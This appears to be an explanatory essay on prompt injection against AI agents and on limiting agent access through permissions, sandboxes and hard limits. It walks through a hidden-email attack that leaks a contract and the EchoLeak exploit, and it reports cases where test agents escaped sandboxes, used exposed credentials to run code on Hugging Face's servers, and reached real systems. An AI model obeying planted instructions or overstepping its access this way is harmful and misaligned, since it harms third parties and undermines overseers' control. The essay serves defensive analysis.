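Most software keeps commands apart from data. If somebody types "delete all files" into a spreadsheet cell, the program only displays the words. But in the tool loop, the model reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and each tool's result as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers around each part, and training can teach a model to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. This is only a learned tendency, though, and a cleverly worded page can overcome it.

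The model also can't ignore what it reads, because it couldn't summarise an email that had no influence on its answer. Sometimes the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps of a checklist.

Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection. In that older attack, someone types a database command into a web form field, such as the one for a name, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the program's own command and the user's text to the database separately, but a language model has no second input for untrusted text. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into breaking its rules.

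Tools determine how much damage an injection can do. If a chat-only model follows malicious instructions in a web page, the user gets a bad summary. The security company Forcepoint rates a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk, but one that can send emails, run terminal commands or make payments as a high-impact target, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026).

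### From a hostile email to a leaked contract

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to their email and file storage, and asks it every morning to summarise the new messages:

1. A stranger sends the user a sales pitch. Below it, in white text on a white background, is a request for any AI assistant to forward the company's newest supplier contract to an outside address. The stranger needs only the user's email address.
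2. The model fetches the new messages, which requires permission to read the mailbox. The hidden request enters its context with everything else.
3. If the model treats the request as part of its job, it searches the user's files and opens the contract. This requires access to private documents.
4. The model sends an email with the contract attached. This requires permission to write to any address without the user's approval.
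5. The model writes the morning summary. The hidden text may also have asked it to leave this message out, in which case the user sees nothing unusual.

Every tool call here is valid and uses a permission the user granted, so MCP's access tokens wouldn't stop the attack. The attack fails if the assistant lacks the access needed at step 2, 3 or 4. But removing the email tool might not be enough, since the assistant can also leak stolen text by including it in a web address it requests.

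### From Bing Chat to the lethal trifecta

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could plant instructions in text that a model would later retrieve, and called this indirect prompt injection. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers compared reading untrusted text to running a stranger's program.

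They also predicted attacks on assistants that barely existed yet. An assistant that reads and sends email could leak personal data or forward the hostile message to the user's contacts, whose assistants would do the same, spreading it like a computer worm. Other attacks work even on assistants that have no tools for taking action. A planted instruction can make a search assistant hide a source or summarise it wrongly, and users may trust the result because it sounds authoritative.

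In June 2025 Willison named three conditions for data theft, which he called the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. In the example above, the contract is the private data, the sales pitch is the untrusted content, and the email tool is the way out. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with all three, and he lists 14 cases that researchers found in products from ChatGPT to Slack between 2023 and early 2025. The companies fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the way out, not by teaching the model to recognise the attack.

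A company can do this for its own product, but it can't do much for users who combine tools from several sources through MCP. Sometimes a single server creates the risk. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish changes where an outsider would see them.

Attackers have begun to try this on the open web. Help Net Security reports that Google searched an archive of two to three billion pages a month and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common they are. Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Many of the other injections were pranks, such as a request to "Tweet like a bird", and neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

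### EchoLeak

The assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot works with a company's emails and documents, so it meets the first two of Willison's conditions. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw that made it meet the third. An outsider could send an employee one specially written email, and Copilot would later leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had defences against this, but according to Reddy and Gujral's case study of the attack, *EchoLeak*, it combined several tricks to get past a filter for injected instructions and a safeguard that removed suspicious links. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says the attack extended a known method of hiding private data in a web address, which researchers had already used against a dozen products.

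The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to the security company Field Effect, so customers didn't have to install anything. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), there is no evidence that anyone used it maliciously. EchoLeak shows that such a theft was possible in a widely sold product, and that an attacker can design one message to defeat two safeguards.

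### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of injections until it stops obeying them. The usual method is to run an automated attack tool against the model, keep every attack that works, and retrain the model on the collection. More attacks don't necessarily make a better collection, however. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B on attacks from two such tools:

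| Attack tool | Working attacks collected | Worst result after training |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They think attack tools get stuck on one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and reword it thousands of times. The 40 tasks were ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained model, so the rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

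The researchers then built PIPETTE. It rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

Training an agent to resist hidden instructions often makes it less useful, because it can learn to abandon the task whenever something looks suspicious. PIPETTE seems to avoid this. When nobody was attacking, the trained model completed 64.95% of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo test, compared with 61.86% before training. The improvement is just three tasks and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that training made the model worse at them.

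### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that looks for injections before the main model reads a text. One filter, PromptGuard, discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks because the discarded emails and documents also contained information it needed. An attacker who only wants to stop an agent from working could exploit this by adding a crude injection to a useful document.

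Filters can also inspect actions. Anthropic's "auto mode" scans what Claude reads for injections, and a second program reviews risky actions before they happen. In tests of Claude Opus 5 controlling a browser, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time without these safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). This is a very good result, but a filter that blocked every action would also stop every attack. A buyer should therefore ask how many legitimate tasks the safeguards interrupt.

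Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording a message until a version gets past the filter.

### Asking the user

The harness can also pause at step 4 for the user's approval before sending the email. A user who sees an unknown address and an attached contract will probably refuse. This defence doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack, and it doesn't interrupt the user while the model is only reading.

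How much protection user approval gives depends on how carefully the user reads. Someone who approves thirty harmless actions in a day may well approve the next one without looking. Meta's security guide *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) warns about people blindly confirming such requests. Requiring approval also makes an always-on assistant wait until the user returns.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's rule limits the combination of abilities instead of trying to detect attacks. In any one session, an agent that runs without supervision should have at most two of these:

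- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

This is close to Willison's trifecta, which Meta cites, but C is broader. An injected instruction to delete a company's database doesn't require a way to send anything out, and the Rule of Two covers it. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, and each version loses something:

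| Abilities kept | How Email-Bot changes | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads only email from trusted senders | Help with messages from strangers |
| A and C | It has no access to private data | Most of the point of an email assistant |
| A and B | It sends only to trusted recipients or after approval | Unattended replies to new contacts |

An agent can also change versions partway through a task. It might research a question on the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal documents.

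Meta doesn't give a success rate for the rule. If the developer really has removed one of the three abilities, the attack in the walk-through can't be completed, however persuasive the email is. But deciding what counts as "trusted" takes judgement, since an attacker may take over a friend's account, or a friend may unknowingly forward a hostile message. The rule also doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as a misleading summary. Meta admits that some of the most wanted products, including background assistants, are hard to fit into it.

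### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent keep more of its abilities by separating planning from reading untrusted data. Say a user asks the agent to find the amount on a supplier's latest invoice and send it to the accounts department. One model is given only this request and writes a program that finds the supplier's newest email, extracts the amount and sends it to accounts. A second model reads the email, but it has no tools and can only fill in the amount. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks which values came from untrusted text.

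A hidden request to forward a contract now has no effect on the plan, because the planning model never reads it. The software can also block private data from going to an address taken from a stranger's email. The attacker can still corrupt a value the second model reports, for example by getting it to report €9,000 for a €900 invoice.

An agent whose plan is fixed in advance can't adapt as easily when an email contains something unexpected, and agents are useful largely because they can adapt to the last result. For some requests, such as "do whatever the supplier asks in this email", nobody can write the plan without reading the email first.

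Willison called CaMeL a promising new direction, but application developers have to build such designs into their products, so users who combine tools themselves don't benefit. Microsoft's FIDES also relies on controlling where information can flow, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Both are meant to make certain attacks impossible, whereas training and filters make them less likely.

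### Attack success rates in 2026

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs the best-known benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The version that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5 has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and screen control. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

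| Model | Published | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 20.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
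| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The July figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, a safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Schneier (2026) quotes most of them in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The December figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

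Models shouldn't be ranked across the two dates, because the test probably changed between December and July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark. iAfrica reports that Google's models did best in December, with Anthropic's close behind, although Opus 5's 2.0% in July is lower than either Gemini score. The gap between 2% and 94% is far too large for a change in the test to explain. It matters most to companies that run an open model such as Nemotron on their own computers, where no developer adds safeguards for them.

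The testers also have some ties to AI companies. Anthropic helped develop the July benchmark with Gray Swan and British and American government institutes, according to TechFeed. Gray Swan (2026) also does private evaluations for AI companies, but it says it pays for its public ones itself and keeps full control over the findings.

Attack success rates vary at least as much with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports February results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the same model controlled a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A company that quoted only its coding result would be very misleading about the risk to an agent that uses a screen.

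Some companies publish far fewer figures than Anthropic, which is partly why Anthropic's are easier to criticise. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI gave only one score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks through connectors, and that Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### Why 1% can be too much

PYMNTS reports that Anthropic measured a 1% success rate against an attacker who adapts and combines several techniques, a figure that it describes as a "meaningful risk". If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

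**P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If each email containing hidden instructions has an independent 1% chance of hijacking the model, the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%. An attacker can send that many at almost no cost, and most of the failures go unnoticed.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan's older benchmark in 2025, which can be compared with what the formula predicts from the first figure:

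| Attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula is fairly close for 10 attempts and much too pessimistic for 100. Some scenarios probably resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly, so further attempts add little once the weak ones have failed. (The measured 63% matches the result of the 1% example by coincidence.) An attacker who knows which scenarios are weak can target them directly, so this pattern doesn't necessarily leave attackers worse off.

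Average success rates also hide differences in skill between attackers. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, which covered injection and other kinds of attack, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 people succeeded at all, so the best attackers' success rate must be well above 2.8%.

An attacker may not need to target the same person repeatedly. If they send one message to 100,000 people whose assistants read their email, and it works on 0.2% of them, 200 people lose data, even though each person's risk was only one in 500.

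### Whether the problem can be solved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes the strongest view of recent progress, based on the 129 scenarios in which no attack succeeded. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matches or outperforms Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (2026), but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

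Others doubt that a complete solution is possible with current models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Meta calls it a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Their reason is that models read instructions and outside content as a single stream of text. Training changes how likely a model is to obey a planted instruction, but it can't cover every possible wording, and attackers can choose theirs after training ends.

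The measurements support the claim that there has been progress, but not that the problem is solved. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but even if these were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be up to 2.3% (at 95% confidence). They aren't a random sample, because real attackers look for whatever the test left out. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark built around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding such weaknesses, but its report is consistent with Gray Swan's results, in which some attacks succeeded against even the best models.

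Attackers are changing their methods too. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, says they now use long passages resembling computer code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. A success rate measured in July therefore applies only to attacks people had thought of by then, so a company that relies on it has to keep testing.

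## Limiting what a model may do rather than what it knows

If a company can't count on a model to ignore every hostile instruction, it can still limit the damage when the model obeys one. Meta's Rule of Two does this by removing one of three abilities. The idea of limiting what a model can do is older than today's assistants, and its early supporters worried about how people could safely use AI systems that knew far more than their users.

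### Broad knowledge and a narrow task

Developers don't have to keep a system ignorant to keep it safe, according to Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The main example is machine translation. A translation program gets better as it learns more about sport, chemistry, history and human motives, because people write about all of these. Its job stays the same, however. In programmers' notation, it is a function of type

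**string → string**

which means that text goes in and text comes out. Extra knowledge improves the translation without adding to the list of things the program can do.

Drexler notes that developers normally limit a task in four respects: its purpose, its scope of action, its resources and its permissible side effects. A system for studying cancer, for example, would run experiments in particular laboratories. Splitting a large job among such systems also lets supervisors monitor the requests they send each other. A request for help with food preparation would be normal from a system that organises food production, but a request for help with making neurotoxins should set off an alarm.

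The type string → string doesn't by itself limit what a model can do, though. A chat-only model has that type, and so does the model inside an agent that can empty a bank account. Developers trained the translation program only to translate, whereas a general model can produce a tool call or a computer command as easily as a French sentence, so the limit has to come from whatever receives its text. Drexler left open how many tasks would turn out to be like translation, and warned that the same broad knowledge could be enormously risky in a company run by AI purely for profit.

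### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, had made a related proposal in 2012, while helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute wanted to make sure that any future superhuman AI would have goals compatible with human values. Karnofsky thought it was neglecting a simpler option, software like Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but only displays them. Both kinds of system begin with the same step:

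1. Calculate which action A would do most to increase some quantity P, given the data D.
2. A tool then explains A to the user. An agent carries A out.

Most software keeps choosing an action separate from carrying it out, so programmers can leave out the instruction to carry it out. Karnofsky's tool works from a fixed data set, perhaps with a few preset, safe ways to collect more. If it needs other data, it shows the user what it needs and why. People could later drop particular review steps once those had proved reliable.

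In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern replied that agents would outcompete tools anyway, for two reasons. The first is economic. The steps that people still do limit how much software can speed up a whole process, just as the rest of the work limits how much faster coding can speed up releases. As the software improves, those steps take up a larger share of the time, so there is more to gain from automating them. People may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first improved the program's choices, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

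Gwern's second reason is that agents should be better at thinking too, because they can choose which data to examine and how long to work on a problem. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it never has to do worse than a tool. This assumes it has learned when acting doesn't help, which the models that became less accurate after fruitless searches had not.

The market so far supports Gwern's first point, since tools that act now make up most of the downloads Stein counted. But the second argument mostly concerns gathering and processing information. A deep-research agent chooses every search and page, but it only reads. A company could therefore get much of the benefit to the agent's thinking without letting it change anything. The main drawback would be the time people spend carrying out its advice.

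### What an evaluator must assume about later access

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave evaluators a vocabulary for this in 2023. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, distinguish three sets of things a system can do:

- Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do if it had any affordances at all.
- Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
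- Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain from where it is.

The sets fit inside one another:

**contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute**

For example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but has a web browser can open a calculator page, so the sum is within its reachable capabilities. More worryingly, a very capable system that can only exchange text with researchers through a terminal might persuade them to give it internet access.

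Giving a model a new tool expands what it can do without any retraining. An evaluator who tested a model without email can't assume the result still holds after someone connects a mailbox. The evaluator has to test the model with every kind of access it might later get, or limit the conclusion to the access it has now and require a new test before anyone extends that access. Sharkey and colleagues recommend audits before any such extension, including new plugins and wider release. If a developer publishes the model itself, so that anyone can run it with any tools, the evaluator has to assume the widest access from the start.

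Failed attempts are also weak evidence, because behavioural tests can show that a system is able to do something but can't conclusively show that it isn't. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, such as that the testers have considered every serious threat and drawn out the model's full ability. Developers should also have to state and defend their assumptions about what access the model will have later.

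### Seven limits and their costs

Suppose a company lets an agent order its office supplies. (The figures below are invented.)

With read-only access, the agent can compare prices and check the stock cupboard's records, but it can't place an order or change a record. The restriction works best if the supplier's website enforces it, because a forbidden request then fails whatever the model writes. The agent can still give bad advice, or leak what it reads if it has a way to send data out. The drawback is that an employee has to place every order.

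A list of permitted sites keeps the agent away from hostile pages on other sites and from unknown servers that could receive stolen data. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, and an agent limited to five suppliers' sites will never find a cheaper sixth supplier. The list also gives little protection if one of its sites lets strangers post text or receive files.

Spending caps work without anyone having to tell good purchases from bad ones. A cap of €300 a day limits a day's loss to €300, but only if it applies to the company's whole account, because twenty copies of the agent with €300 each could spend €6,000 a day. The cap also blocks a sensible purchase such as a €900 printer.

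Expiring credentials are passwords or access tokens that stop working after a set time. They limit how long a thief, or an agent that has gone wrong, can continue:

**greatest loss = daily cap × days until the credential expires**

Shortening a credential's life from 90 days to one day cuts the amount at risk from €27,000 to €300. But an agent can still do a lot of damage in a day, and a long job may stop halfway when its credential expires. Automatic renewal prevents the interruption but brings back much of the original risk.

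In a sandbox, a faulty program can delete every file it finds without affecting the company's own computers, but it also can't use the data or software on them. Developers therefore add connections so that the agent can do real work, and each connection is a possible way out of the sandbox.

Requiring an employee to confirm an agent's consequential steps can stop a mistake that no rule anticipated, such as ordering 500 chairs for a company of five people. But if the agent asks 40 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read, the employee either loses 20 minutes a day or starts approving without looking. Asking only about new suppliers and large orders keeps requests rare, though someone has to decide in advance which steps matter.

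If an agent's actions are reversible, people can correct its mistakes afterwards. The company can hold each order for an hour before sending it, though this also delays urgent orders. It can also keep deleted records for 30 days, in a backup that the agent must not be able to delete. The company still can't take back a confidential file once a stranger has it.

### One general tool in place of many

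The main objection to limits of this kind is that a single general tool can replace all the narrow ones a company has withheld. An agent with a terminal and internet access doesn't need an email tool, because it can write a program that sends email. It can also write one that places orders, or install a browser, so withholding the narrow tools only slows it down a little.

The usual reply is that a program needs more than a terminal to act on outside systems. To pay from the company's account, it needs a network route to the bank and a credential that the bank accepts. The company can block the route, and the bank will refuse a request without a valid credential, however well the model writes code. A program running in a terminal with no network connection can do calculations but can't email anyone.

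This is a good reply if the company knows about every route (including indirect ones through services it has allowed) and every credential the agent could find (including other people's), but neither condition held in 2026.

### Access intended and access that existed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than its customers' versions have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes, many without internet access. They could install software through an internal OpenAI service, but that service could reach the internet, and agents in separate sandboxes could leave files on it. The agents exploited flaws in the service to send messages to one another and requests to the internet.

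The agents also found working credentials that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, had exposed publicly. They then ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. No person had told them to do this. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then went back to trying to solve its task.

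The agents' unintended internet access began on 26 May. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of it that month, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the software service in early July didn't know about the agents' messages. The company rebuilt the service, and by 8 July the agents had regained both routes. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the whole incident came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unintended access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded that some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

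The test itself probably made things worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. A developer can reduce the pressure to keep trying by accepting "I can't do this" as a proper way to finish.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, according to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*. Anthropic's models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. The test environments, run by an outside partner, Irregular, were supposed to be offline, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left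 them online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The instructions may have done harm, since a model told that everything is simulated has less reason to leave a real company's server alone.

Axios adds that Meta has also reported models breaking into real systems during tests before release.

These were mostly tests of hacking, so an agent that orders printer paper is presumably much less likely to behave this way. The cases are still a serious problem for the reply about routes and credentials. OpenAI had restricted the network but overlooked what an indirect route made possible, and in Anthropic's tests the restriction everyone relied on wasn't there. The cases show that a setting called "no internet access" isn't enough, though not that isolation is useless, since neither involved a machine with no outside connection at all. A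 company has to assume that the agent may reach anything a permitted service can reach, and check the restrictions from inside the sandbox before it lets a capable model in. OpenAI has since begun building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access further.

### Impossible actions and declined ones

If an agent has no route to an action or permission for it, directly or indirectly, it cannot take that action, whichever model is running and whatever instructions a hostile email contains. If the agent could take the action but the model declines, the protection depends on the model's behaviour, which may change with a new version, an odd instruction or a task it can't finish any other way. Sharkey and colleagues call a model's tendency to behave in a certain way a propensity, and note that propensities are harder to test than capabilities. A single success proves that a model can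 do something, but showing that it tends not to requires a representative sample of situations.

OpenAI's internal computer use safety benchmark mainly measures what models decline to do. It consists of screen-control tasks that OpenAI selected because they tend to provoke misbehaviour, and a lower score is better. OpenAI ran all the models in the same plain harness, without its usual confirmation rules. It also tested two of them with Auto-review, a safeguard that checks an agent's actions and can refuse them:

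| Model | Model alone | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

OpenAI published these figures, from its own test, in the launch post for the model that came first. They are more useful for comparing OpenAI's two models than for ranking its rivals. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so 2.4% isn't the rate a user should expect in everyday work.

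Auto-review removed about 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes but only 25% of Astra's. If it had been as effective with Astra, Astra's rate of bad outcomes with auto-review would have been about 0.5%, not 1.8%. Astra's remaining mistakes may look more like legitimate actions, or there may be so few of them that the difference is due to chance. Either way, a company can't assume that a second safeguard will remove the same share of mistakes from every model.

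OpenAI also wrote a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model with a hard or impossible task can go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around a refusal by Auto-review, even when OpenAI had made the check easy to evade and the task was impossible otherwise. That is a big improvement in the behaviour that caused the trouble in July, but a test modelled on a known incident can't show how Astra will behave in an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when it asked the models to evade monitoring, which weakens one safeguard that would catch a lapse.

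OpenAI warns that the extra checks can also interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review an action before the task continues, while in software built on OpenAI's programming interface the task stops.

A company can't make every bad action impossible and still have a useful agent, since an agent allowed to email suppliers can always send them a foolish email. Hard limits are worth the lost usefulness when they cover actions whose damage the company couldn't undo, such as making large payments or accessing customers' medical records. The company can leave minor choices, such as which printer paper to buy, to the model.
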